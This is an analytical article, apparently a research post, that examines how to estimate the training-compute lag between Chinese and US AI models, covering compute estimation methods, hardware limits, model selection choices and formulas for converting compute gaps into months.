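The method is nearly useless when both the active parameter count and the token count are missing. Entrepreneur's *From TikTok to Frontier AI* discusses a ByteDance model, still in training, that may have 10 trillion parameters. If 3–9% of them were active and ByteDance used 35 trillion tokens, the compute would be between 6 × 10^25 and 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP, before allowing for any error in the token count. A lag estimate should not include a model if only its total parameter count has been reported.

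### Doubao-pro and GLM-4

Two Chinese models from 2024 strongly affect estimates of the lag because they used so much training compute so early. In its mid-2025 list, Epoch AI estimates 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP for ByteDance's Doubao-pro and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP for Zhipu AI's GLM-4. It calculated both figures from parameter counts and dataset sizes and labelled them "High-precision".

The list gives only the compute estimates and refers readers to each model's database record for the inputs. We can still work out the product of the inputs from each estimate. For example, 500 billion active parameters and 8.3 trillion tokens would give Doubao-pro's estimate, and 200 billion and 10 trillion would give GLM-4's. These pairs are only illustrations, since others would give the same totals.

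The label describes the method, and the estimate is only as accurate as the two numbers used in it. The most important check is whether the parameter count is active or total. If Doubao-pro is a mixture-of-experts model and the calculation used its total, the true compute is below 10^25 FLOP unless at least 40% of the parameters are active. No large mixture-of-experts model discussed here has a share near that. The estimate for GLM-4 is only 20% above the threshold, so a modest overestimate of either input could mean the true figure is below it.

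Doubao-pro's estimate is also surprisingly high. It is more than seven times the figure for DeepSeek-V3 and slightly above the central estimate for Kimi K3, which came out two years later. This is possible because ByteDance had far more hardware than most Chinese developers, but an analyst should check the record's sources before relying on the number. They should also note when they read the record, since Epoch AI may have revised the value since mid-2025. The model version matters too, which Epoch AI's entry for GLM-4 identifies as "0116". Developers often replace the model behind a commercial name, and a later version's size or data may not apply to the first one.

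### Chip counts and training time

If neither the parameter count nor the token count is available, the hardware formula may still work. Several of the American estimates depend on it. Epoch AI derived its figure for Grok-3 from the training time, the available hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk. Its GPT-4 estimate uses secondhand reports of the hardware and duration, and Epoch AI cites it as an example of its "Speculative" grade, which allows for an error of about a factor of 31 in either direction. Weak estimates distort the lag equally whether they are for American or Chinese models.

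Utilisation is harder than usual to guess for Chinese models. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) assumes 15–35% for pre-training by MiniMax and Z.ai, instead of Epoch AI's usual 30–50%, because the H800 has weaker memory and slower connections. DeepSeek nevertheless reached 39% on H800s. Using 40% instead of 25% raises an estimate by 60% and changes a converted lag by about five months. Utilisation is lower still for reinforcement learning, because it consists largely of generating text. The article gives a range of 5–20% for reinforcement learning in the main text but 1–10% in the appendix.

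It is easy to overlook downtime when estimating compute. If a developer reportedly used 10,000 chips for 60 days, the total is 600,000 chip-days, but some of that time was lost to failures and restarts. Cunningham assumes that large Chinese clusters make progress only 40–75% of the time. If utilisation is 30% during that time, the useful share of peak performance is 12–23%.

Sometimes the details a developer discloses help identify a chip it doesn't name. Meituan said the accelerators it used for LongCat-2.0 had less memory than the H800's 80 gigabytes. This rules out Huawei's Ascend 910C, which has 128, and the newer Ascend 950 series, which has at least 112. Cunningham concludes that the chip was probably an Ascend 910B, which has 64 gigabytes, or something similar.

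In the same analysis, Cunningham estimated that LongCat-2.0 took 1.7 million accelerator-days by calculating how long 910B-class chips would need to perform the counted 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Dividing the compute by those accelerator-days therefore gives back the assumed chip speed and does not confirm the compute. Only Meituan's own, vaguer figure provides an independent check.

### Why hardware is a sensitive subject

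Chinese developers have reasons not to disclose which chips they use, whether American or Chinese. US export controls prohibit sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, so a developer that reports using them may have to explain how it got them. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought tens of thousands of high-performance Nvidia chips into China in 2024, in addition to the roughly one million chips that Nvidia could legally sell there. A developer that reports using Huawei's chips could face American sanctions, because US rules effectively blacklist those chips worldwide.

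Companies also have reasons to advertise their use of domestic hardware. The Chinese government encourages it, and a successful training run is good publicity. In its announcement, Meituan emphasised that the accelerators were domestic but did not name the manufacturer, which fits the incentives both to advertise and to conceal. We should therefore expect public statements about hardware to be selective.

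Even disclosures about chips may not concern training. Moonshot AI's launch page for K3 describes a test in which models optimised software for Nvidia's Hopper chips and a "GPGPU from an alternative vendor". Tom's Hardware (2026) identifies the Nvidia chip as the H200. These details show which chips Moonshot AI could use for that test, but not where it trained K3.

### Benchmark imputation

Benchmark imputation infers a model's training compute from its test scores. Epoch AI used it for many of the closed models on its 2025 list, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GLM-4-Plus. The procedure has four steps:

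1. Collect scores on many benchmarks for models with known compute and for the model in question.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, to the scores of the known models against the logarithm of their compute.
3. Read the curve backwards to find the compute that corresponds to the unknown model's score.
4. Take the median of the results across all the benchmarks.

In its simplest form, the curve for one benchmark is

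score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − m))),

where x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, m is the value of x at which models score 50%, and k sets how steep the curve is. Reading it backwards means solving for x:

x = m + (1/k) × ln(score / (1 − score)).

Suppose that m is 24.5 and k is 2, which are made-up values. A score of 80% then implies 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and a score of 85% implies 2.3 × 10^25, about 1.5 times as much. But going from 90% to 95% raises the estimate from 4.0 × 10^25 to 9.4 × 10^25, a factor of 2.4. The curve is nearly flat at the top, so a small change in the score produces a large change in the estimate. Benchmarks that leading models have almost solved are therefore of little use for estimating compute.

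To test the method, Epoch AI removed models with known compute from the data one at a time, refitted the curves and estimated the removed model's compute. The estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5.0. An error of a factor of 2.2 changes the lag by about nine months when the compute gap is converted to time.

The results for Chinese models were all too high.

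| Model left out | Actual compute | Imputed compute | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 4.6 times |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP | 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.1 times |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 1.9 times |

Three models are too few to establish a general bias, and Epoch AI's test also overestimated the training compute of some of Meta's models. But there are good reasons to expect imputation to overestimate compute for Chinese developers.

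The method can overestimate the compute of a model trained more efficiently than those used to fit the curves, and developers with less compute have more to gain from efficiency. Moonshot AI claims that K3's design and training methods make it about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. If that is right, curves fitted to models as efficient as K2 would put K3 at 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP when its real figure was 2.2 × 10^25. Epoch AI reduces this problem by fitting the curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, but the comparison group has to be updated as methods improve. For the same reason, Epoch AI did not impute the compute of Gemini 2.0 Pro, which was newer than the other models. It also excluded reasoning models, whose scores depend partly on how much computing they do while answering.

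Distillation, in which a model learns from the answers of a stronger one, has a similar effect. The student's scores partly reflect the teacher's training, which is not counted in the student's compute. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's claim that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. Even if each exchange had 5,000 tokens, an illustrative figure, they would total about 65 billion tokens, less than half a percent of a 15-trillion-token dataset. Training on them would add very little to MiniMax's compute but could noticeably raise its models' scores.

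It is much harder to tell how much distillation explains a particular model's scores. Denain and Wu note that GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude, but they put little weight on this because the model could have learned to do so from AI-generated text on the web. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who heads the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that K3's performance challenges the view that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from American ones.

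Developers can also train for particular tests by choosing data that resemble the questions, or accidentally include the questions themselves. Taking the median across benchmarks protects against tuning for one or two of them, but not if a developer has tuned for most of the well-known ones, which are also the ones with enough published scores to be useful for imputation.

Financial disclosures provide some evidence about the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP that Epoch AI imputed to GLM-4-Plus, the highest Chinese estimate on its 2025 list. Denain and Wu assume rental prices of $1.50 to $3 per H800-hour. At those prices, and with their range for utilisation, that much compute would cost between $43 million and $202 million. Z.ai (then Zhipu AI) reported spending $216 million on all research computing from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Denain and Wu estimate that 12.3% of this, or $27 million, paid for the final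 runs of every model the company released from late 2024 to September 2025.

I think imputation probably overestimated GLM-4-Plus's compute, because even at the lowest price, its final run would have cost more than the final runs of all the models in the following year. Z.ai could have spent unusually heavily on GLM-4-Plus, which came out just before that period, but this seems less likely. The comparison is not completely independent, since the $27 million relies on Epoch AI's compute estimates for the later models.

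If we impute both countries' compute from benchmark scores, we measure a capability lag and express it in FLOP. If Chinese models are more efficient, this method overestimates their compute relative to that of US models, so the compute gap looks smaller than it is. This bias doesn't cancel out in the ratio, as it would if it affected both countries' models equally. Epoch AI warns against using imputed values to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, and its database has a field for filtering them out, which is also useful when estimating the lag.

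Scores also affected which models Epoch AI considered for its list. To find large Chinese models, its researchers used two China-focused leaderboards and examined every model that ranked above those known to have used just under 10^25 FLOP. This method is sensible, but it can miss a model that used a lot of compute and performed badly. Missing such a model can make the matched-level lag look longer than it is.

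### DeepSeek's 16,000 Huawei chips

A developer's known hardware sets an upper limit on what it could have trained in a given time. In July 2026, a transcript of a private meeting between DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and potential investors leaked online. According to Cunningham, Liang reportedly said that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei accelerators, which he compared to 4,000 of Nvidia's B-series chips. Bloomberg then reported that DeepSeek had paused further fundraising and that the leak had frustrated Liang. This reaction suggests the leak was genuine but does not confirm the number of chips.

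To calculate the ceiling, assume that all 16,000 chips work on one run for 90 days. The Ascend 910C has a 16-bit peak of 752 TFLOP/s in Blablová and Rahman's data. With Cunningham's assumptions of 30% utilisation and at most 75% uptime, the fleet could perform

16,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 752 trillion × 0.30 × 0.75 = 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The calculation should also cover the newer 950 series, which Liang mentioned. Cunningham estimates that a training run of K3's size, taken as 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, would need about 27,000 Ascend 950DT chips for 90 days. At that rate, 16,000 of them could perform about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP in the same period.

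| Chip | Compute of 16,000 chips in 90 days |
|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 0.6–1.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Ascend 910C | 1.1–2.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Ascend 950DT | 0.5–2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, central estimate 1.4 × 10^25 |

Starting from Liang's 4,000 Nvidia chips instead would overstate the training compute. At a peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s and 40% utilisation, they would give 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the central estimate for the 950DT. His four-to-one ratio is reasonable for running models, where memory speed is often the limit, but for training, Cunningham equates one Nvidia GB300 with eight to ten Huawei chips.

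DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to pre-train, so a fleet of 950DTs could have done it in about two months. But this is almost no evidence of where DeepSeek trained it, because other clusters could have done it too. Even the 2,048 H800s used for V3 would have needed only about five months at the speed DeepSeek reported for that model.

The timing also makes it less likely that this fleet pre-trained V4. DeepSeek released the V4 preview in April 2026, three months before the leak, and must have finished pre-training before that. Nobody has established how many of the chips it had by then. The 950DT was not due until late 2026, and the 910C was available but doesn't natively support the 8-bit format that DeepSeek uses for training.

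DeepSeek also uses its chips to serve customers. Cunningham estimates that its paid services process 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, while the whole fleet could realistically handle 3.1 to 4.8 trillion if it ran only V4-Pro, or 11 to 17 trillion if it mostly ran the smaller V4-Flash. Serving customers could therefore take up much of the fleet's capacity, so 90 days of uninterrupted training is an upper bound.

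Reuters reported that DeepSeek used Huawei's Ascend chips for some of V4's training. DeepSeek may have used them for reinforcement learning or other post-training, which Huawei's chips handle relatively well. Huawei did not specify the stage in its statement. Past practice suggests that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Nvidia chips. Blablová and Rahman found that developers trained over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware. Some large Chinese companies also planned to serve models on Huawei's chips to keep their Nvidia chips for training.

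The ceiling applies only to these 16,000 chips. DeepSeek also has Nvidia hardware. According to The Decoder, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis points out that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad. Even if a count of one fleet shows that it was too small for a particular run, the developer may have been able to train the model elsewhere.

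## Choosing the Chinese and US models to compare

Anyone measuring the lag has to decide which models count as Chinese, what to compare them with and which models to leave out. Some of these decisions hardly affect the result, but choosing a country's latest flagship instead of its largest model can change the estimated lag by almost two years. The US data are also incomplete under any selection rule, because there appears to be no published compute estimate for any closed US model released in 2026.

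### Chinese, American or neither

In its January 2025 study, Epoch AI counted a model as Chinese if at least one of the developers was headquartered in the People's Republic of China. This rule is easy to apply, but it can understate the lag, because a joint project counts as Chinese even if a foreign partner supplied most of the compute. Classifying models by the lead developer's headquarters would avoid this problem but require judging who led each project. The two rules should rarely give different results for the largest models, because most of them come from a single company or from partners in the same country, such as Z.ai and Tsinghua University, which developed GLM-4.5 together.

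Neither rule depends on where the chips were. If a Chinese company trains a model on chips it rents abroad, the model counts as Chinese. That is right for estimating what Chinese developers can train, but not for estimating how much computing power China has within its borders.

China can be compared with the United States alone or with all other countries. Epoch AI compared it with all other countries, but for the largest models both comparisons should give the same result. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has 33 entries. Four are Chinese, and only three come from other countries outside the United States, two from the French company Mistral and one from Saudi Aramco. None of these three was the largest in the world at release, so the largest model outside China was always a US model.

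That holds only if Google DeepMind counts as American. Rahman and colleagues classed DeepMind's models as British until its merger with Google Brain in April 2023 and as multinational afterwards. Epoch AI lists Gemini 3 Flash under both the United Kingdom and the United States in one table of capability scores, but under the United States alone in another table, from August 2026. Filtering for models listed only as American can therefore remove Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which had the highest compute estimate of any model from December 2023 to February 2025. In early 2024, removing it would have lowered the US record from 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP to GPT-4 Turbo's 2.2 × 10^25. Converted to time at growth of 2.9-fold a year, the lag would have been about nine months too short. Comparing China with all other countries avoids the problem.

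### Notable models and other domains

The full database is a better source than the notable set, which can leave out large Chinese models, but it contains more irrelevant models. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025), the full set includes models that its staff came across while studying algorithmic progress or AI for biology. Ranking models by compute filters out most of the irrelevant ones. For US models, the choice of set hardly matters, since a record training run costs far more than the $1 million that makes a model notable.

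Including models that don't work with language affects the estimated lag most in the early years. Two Go-playing programs from DeepMind, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, passed 10^23 FLOP in 2017. The next model at a similar scale, Google's chatbot Meena, appeared in 2020. Keeping the Go programs in the data lengthens the matched-level lag at 10^23 FLOP by about three years, but it means comparing Chinese language models with Go programs. Epoch AI excluded both programs as outliers and kept only language models and multimodal models, which also handle other data such as images.

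Video generators are the difficult cases for recent years. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 were trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, mainly because their videos are better than those of Meta's Movie Gen, which used slightly less. It could not rule out that the Chinese models Kling and Seedance also exceeded 10^25 FLOP. But it has no compute figure for Sora or Veo 2, so adding video models would not give an analyst any more compute figures.

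The order of the filters can matter. Epoch AI first selected the largest models of each period and then removed those that weren't language models. Selecting language models first would bring in language models from before 2020 that were far smaller than the largest AI models of their time.

### The largest model or the latest one

A country's record model is the one trained with the most compute, while a flagship is the model that a developer currently presents as its best. Each new GPT generation used to be OpenAI's largest model, but GPT-5 was trained with less compute than GPT-4.5, which came out a little over five months earlier. The August 2026 table lists GPT-5 at 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP and GPT-4.5 at 3.8 × 10^26. The largest figure for a US model from 2025 is 5.0 × 10^26, for xAI's Grok 4. Comparing a Chinese model with GPT-5 instead of Grok 4 shortens the converted lag by 1.9 years.

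Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes GPT-5's lower compute to post-training. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI roughly estimates that developers could cut pre-training compute tenfold and still get the same performance. For example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could now match an older one with $200 million of pre-training and the same amount of post-training.

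This explains how OpenAI could outperform GPT-4.5 with less compute, but not why it didn't use the new methods on an equally large model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI was short of time. Post-training a larger model takes more experiments, and the high-quality data for it take time to design and collect. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and many people had expected a GPT-5 as early as November 2023. I find this account of the incentives convincing, though Epoch AI is inferring OpenAI's reasons from the outside.

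The argument covers only the final training run. OpenAI probably used more total compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, since its spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A smaller flagship therefore doesn't mean the developer had less compute.

Other leading models followed the same pattern as GPT-5. Epoch AI notes that most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, while the largest runs grew about fivefold a year. To measure a lag in training compute, I would compare record models, because they show how much compute each country's developers can put into a single run, whereas flagships show how much went into the models people use.

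Analysts should use the same rule to choose models from both countries. Comparing Grok 4, which set a US record for training compute, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese flagship, gives a converted lag of 3.7 years. Using the larger Kimi K3 instead of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, at the 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP estimated earlier, gives a lag of 2.9 years.

### Release dates, derivatives and unreleased models

Ideally we would date each model by the end of its training, but developers rarely publish that date, and Epoch AI's database has no field for it. The time between the end of training and release may be short. In March 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had finished pre-training a model code-named Spud and expected to have a "very strong model" in a few weeks.

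Delays between training and release cancel out if they are equally long in both countries. If US developers wait longer, for example to test their models' safety, the lag between release dates is shorter than the lag between the dates when training ended.

A model's announcement and release can also be months apart. Epoch AI gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date of 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced it, and a version release date of 16 April 2025. Using announcement dates for some models and release dates for others can shift the estimated lag by almost four months.

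Fine-tuned models create a different problem, because developers often release several models based on the same pre-training run. Epoch AI's estimates for DeepSeek's models rise only from 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 to 4.2 × 10^24 for DeepSeek-V3.2 a year later. Z.ai's GLM-4.5, GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7, released between August and December 2025, all have the same estimate of 4.4 × 10^24. A trend line through all these releases would make Chinese compute look almost flat, but the reason may be that DeepSeek and Z.ai did not release a model from a new pre-training run.

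Epoch AI's January 2025 study left out separate fine-tunes of other models, such as Med-PaLM, a medical version of Google's PaLM, to avoid counting the same compute more than once. Epoch's study of what drives compute growth also dropped fine-tuned models, because they are less informative about pre-training trends. The database has a field for the base model, which helps analysts find fine-tuned models.

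Dropping every derivative model can exclude too much. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, almost twice what the counting rule gives for Kimi K2, so it seems to have assumed that Moonshot AI continued K2's training with about as much data again. That much extra training justifies a separate data point. I would treat all releases from one pre-training run as a single model unless later training raised total compute by at least half. The exact cut-off is arbitrary, but it should be the same for both countries.

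Some finished models never reach the public. Anthropic, for example, gave Claude Mythos Preview only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. A model like this should count towards the US record if its compute is known, because the developer has shown that it can train a model with that much compute.

It is safer to count a model only after its developer has finished training it, because the developer can stop the run early or abandon it. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list included Llama 4 Behemoth, with a preliminary estimate of 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP, while Meta was still training it. ByteDance is also reportedly training a very large model, which is safer to leave out for now. Developers may also train large models in secret, and as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge, outsiders don't know how many.

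### Which models are missing

Epoch AI warned in January 2025 that it might still cover Chinese models less well than others, despite a focused effort to improve. Its staff find it harder to discover models through Chinese-language documents and websites, but they believe the gaps are limited at the frontier. This is plausible because few Chinese companies have enough chips for a very large training run, and their major releases attract attention.

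Still, Epoch AI searched some developers' releases more thoroughly than others. For the mid-2025 list, it reviewed all recent releases from seven developers that it knew had enough hardware for large-scale training, of which only ByteDance was Chinese. It looked only briefly at other companies in its notable-models data, and otherwise relied on leaderboards and download counts. It was therefore more likely to miss a large model from Alibaba or Tencent than one from Google. Epoch AI also named 22 models that it believed were trained with less than 10^25 FLOP but could not confidently rule out.

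Epoch AI can take a while to add new models. It aims to add the most prominent releases within days, but Rahman and colleagues described an automated search of foreign-language news that was meant to find models within three months of release. A recent download may therefore contain the latest American models but not all the latest Chinese ones, so checking for Chinese releases by hand is worthwhile.

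Epoch AI often has more information about the Chinese models it finds than about US models, because many Chinese developers publish their models' weights and token counts. In the 2024 dataset of 81 large-scale models, 12 of the 19 Chinese models were downloadable (63%), compared with 26 of the other 62 (42%). The largest US developers publish neither the weights nor the token counts of their leading models.

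Developers sometimes disclose very little about training compute. Willison (2025) quoted a note in which Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI used the reported cost to estimate a range of 1.1 × 10^25 to 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP and listed the model at 3.4 × 10^25, roughly the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale.

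Overlooking a Chinese model can make the matched-level lag too long. If Epoch AI has no training compute figure for the largest US model, the US record is too low and the converted lag is too short. The second problem is probably more serious now, because it affects the leading US models of 2026.

Chinese developers are not uniformly open, however. Epoch AI's August 2026 table has no compute figure for GLM-5.2 or Kimi K2.6, even though their weights are public. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP for the closed Qwen3-Max but grades that figure "Speculative". The Chinese compute data are therefore also uncertain, because closed models such as Qwen3-Max and Doubao-pro are among the largest in China.

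### The US reference points

Only a few US models matter for most lag calculations, and the evidence for their compute varies widely.

| Model | Release | Estimate | Basis or grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | Second-hand reports of the hardware and training time |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | December 2023 | 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP | Benchmark imputation combined with known hardware details |
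| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | Parameters and training tokens |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, later 3.5 × 10^26 | Training time, available hardware and statements by xAI and Elon Musk |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, later 3.8 × 10^26 | Benchmark imputation for the first figure, "Likely" for the second |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | "Speculative" |
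| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP | "Speculative" |

Llama 3.1 405B has the best-supported compute estimate, but it was never the US model with the most training compute. GPT-4 and Grok-3 matter most for estimating the lag because they were the first models in Epoch AI's data above 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, respectively. Their compute estimates both depend on hardware information that is hard to verify.

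Epoch AI changed two of the estimates between mid-2025 and August 2026. The lower figure for Grok-3 shortens a converted lag by about three months. The new figure for GPT-4.5 is almost six times the old one, a difference of 20 months when converted to a lag. This change also affects the argument about GPT-5, because under the old figure GPT-5 would have used slightly more compute than GPT-4.5, not less.

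Benchmark imputation probably failed for GPT-4.5 because the model performed poorly for its size. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Imputation assigns too little compute to a large model with disappointing scores and too much to an efficient Chinese one, and both errors make the gap look smaller.

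### No figures for the closed US models of 2026

Epoch AI's August 2026 table lists GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 Beta and Meta's Muse Spark, but the compute column is blank for all five. The confidence column doesn't show which models have compute figures, since Claude Fable 5 is graded "Confident" but has none. The missing figure for Muse Spark is a particular loss because Meta used to publish enough about its Llama models for others to calculate their compute.

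There is some hardware information about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called it the company's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. The article also describes the hardware as 100,000 server racks, which would be 72 times as many chips. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) gives a training time of 90 to 120 days but doesn't name a source for it. If each chip had a 16-bit peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, like Nvidia's B300, and utilisation was 30%, 90 days would give

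100,000 × 90 × 86,400 × 2,250 trillion × 0.30 = 5.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

With 120 days of training at 50% utilisation, the estimate is 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP. Astra could therefore have used about as much compute as Grok 4, or more than twice as much.

I would not use either result as a data point. Infobae may have only assumed the training time to estimate the cost, since using 100,000 chips for 90 to 120 days at its hourly prices gives its total of $500 million to $1 billion. We also don't know whether all the chips worked throughout the run, or how much of the time went to reinforcement learning, where utilisation is much lower.

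The latest US reference point is therefore Grok 4, from July 2025, while Kimi K3 came out in July 2026. Grok 4 took about 23 times as much compute as K3, but this comparison leaves out a year of US growth. If the largest US runs grew four- to fivefold in that year, in line with the long-run trend, the converted lag would be 1.3 to 1.5 years longer. If the higher figure for Astra is now the US record, the converted lag would be about ten months longer. The matched-level lag at 10^25 FLOP is unaffected, because later US models don't change the date of GPT-4.

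Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, but the database is missing too many training compute figures to check this. Epoch AI has also begun to estimate compute by company, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers the computing capacity of five leading developers, including OpenAI. Those estimates combine research, training and inference, so they can put an upper bound on the size of a developer's final training run but cannot replace the missing figures.

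## Turning a compute gap into months

Grok 4 took about 23 times as much compute to train as Kimi K3. At their usual rates of growth, US developers would need 24 months to increase their compute that much, and Chinese developers would need 35. K3 came out 40 months after GPT-4, which took about the same amount of compute. All three figures in months use the same compute estimate for K3, but each measures a different interval.

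### The three formulas

The matched-level lag is a difference between two release dates. For a compute level C, it is

Matched-level lag = date of the first Chinese model with at least C − date of the first US model with at least C.

This measure requires only a threshold and two dates, not a growth rate. At 10^25 FLOP, the lag is the ten months between GPT-4 and GLM-4. The exact lag can't be calculated until a Chinese model reaches the threshold. Grok-3 passed 10^26 FLOP in February 2025, and no Chinese model was known to have done so when K3 came out 17 months later, so the lag at that threshold was at least 17 months and still growing.

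The word "first" matters in the definition because without it, any new model at an old level would appear to set the country back. For example, a small Chinese model released today with the compute of GPT-3 would produce a lag of more than six years. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, uses the same measure to compare open and proprietary models, with scores on a capability index instead of compute. Of 324 open models, its chart includes only the 23 that beat every open model before them.

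The other two measures start from a ratio. If compute grows by a factor g each year, it grows by g^t in t years. Setting g^t equal to the ratio and solving for t gives

Converted lag (in years) = ln(compute ratio) / ln(yearly growth factor).

The catch-up time applies the same formula to two trends, with the Chinese growth factor:

Catch-up time (in years) = ln(US trend today / Chinese trend today) / ln(Chinese yearly growth factor).

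Because the conversion is logarithmic, a 100-fold gap is only twice as long in months as a tenfold one. Each doubling of the ratio adds the same number of months, about five if compute grows 4.8-fold a year. Analysts who have a doubling time instead of a growth factor can multiply it by the number of doublings in the ratio. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, or 17 months if compute doubles every 5.2 months.

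### How long is a tenfold gap?

A common rule, used for example in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, equates a tenfold compute advantage with a lead of one to two years. By the formula, this holds only if compute grows between 3.2-fold a year (a two-year lead) and tenfold a year (a one-year lead).

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% range of four- to sixfold. At the rates in that range, a tenfold gap equals 15 to 20 months of US growth. That is within the rule, but well above its lower end. Older estimates give similar results. Epoch AI once recommended four- to fivefold a year as a summary of the recent trend, and it has also published a rate of 4.4-fold a year for AI models since 2010.

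The rule can't be used to estimate how long Chinese developers would need to close a tenfold gap. At the 2.9-fold annual growth that Epoch AI estimated for China in January 2025, they would need 26 months.

The growth factor also has to describe the same quantity as the ratio. Astral Codex Ten's tenfold advantage compares the two countries' total computing power, which seems to grow more slowly than the size of single training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year worldwide. If America's total grew at that rate, a tenfold advantage would be a 30-month lead.

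| Quantity | Yearly growth | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5-fold | 30 months |
| Training compute of leading Chinese models | 2.9-fold | 26 months |
| Cost of training | 3.5-fold | 22 months |
| Training compute of AI models since 2010 | 4.4-fold | 19 months |
| Training compute of leading non-Chinese models | 4.8-fold | 18 months |
| Training compute of frontier language models since 2020 | 5-fold | 17 months |

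People writing about China cite several kinds of tenfold gap. The spending gap that Epoch AI found between Anthropic and two Chinese rivals is a ratio of company budgets. Astral Codex Ten also cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that America would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 without chip smuggling, or ten times as much with it. Both of those ratios compare new chips. The formula can convert any of these ratios into months using a growth rate for training runs, but the result is not a training-compute lag.

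### Epoch AI's regression of January 2025

The growth rates of 2.9 and 4.8 come from the most detailed published analysis of the lag. Epoch AI took a snapshot of its full database on 7 January 2025 and added compute estimates, imputed from benchmark scores, for 11 important models that lacked them, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding these estimates made no noticeable difference to the main results.

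The snapshot contained 2,361 models. Epoch AI says it dropped those without a publication date or compute figure, which left 485 Chinese models and 1,748 others. These counts seem too high, because even in November 2026 only 1,429 models in the database had a compute figure. Perhaps this step removed only the models without a date, and those without a compute figure dropped out when Epoch AI ranked the models by compute. In that case the final samples would be unaffected.

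Epoch AI first removed separate fine-tunes and the two Go programs. It then kept each model that was among the ten largest in its group at release, and from those kept only the language and multimodal models released since 2018. That left 49 Chinese models and 60 others. Using only models that set a record would have matched the idea of a frontier more closely but left very few data points for a regression.

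Epoch AI then fitted lines to the logarithm of compute:

log10(compute) = a + b × date in years.

The yearly growth factor is 10^b, so a slope of 0.68 means 4.8-fold growth and a slope of 0.46 means 2.9-fold. Because a single line has a constant growth rate, Epoch AI also tried two connected lines with different slopes, and two lines with an upward jump between them. It ruled out downward jumps as implausible for the largest models.

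More flexible lines always fit at least as well, so the choice needs a penalty for complexity. Epoch AI used the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which in its standard form is

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L),

where k is the number of fitted parameters, n is the number of models and L is the likelihood of the data under the fit. Lower is better. With 49 models, each extra parameter adds 3.9 to the BIC, so it has to improve the fit by more than that to be worthwhile. The selection had four steps:

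1. For each type of line, try a breakpoint in every month that leaves at least ten models on both sides, and keep the one with the lowest BIC.
2. Choose the type with the lowest BIC, unless another type is within 2 points of it.
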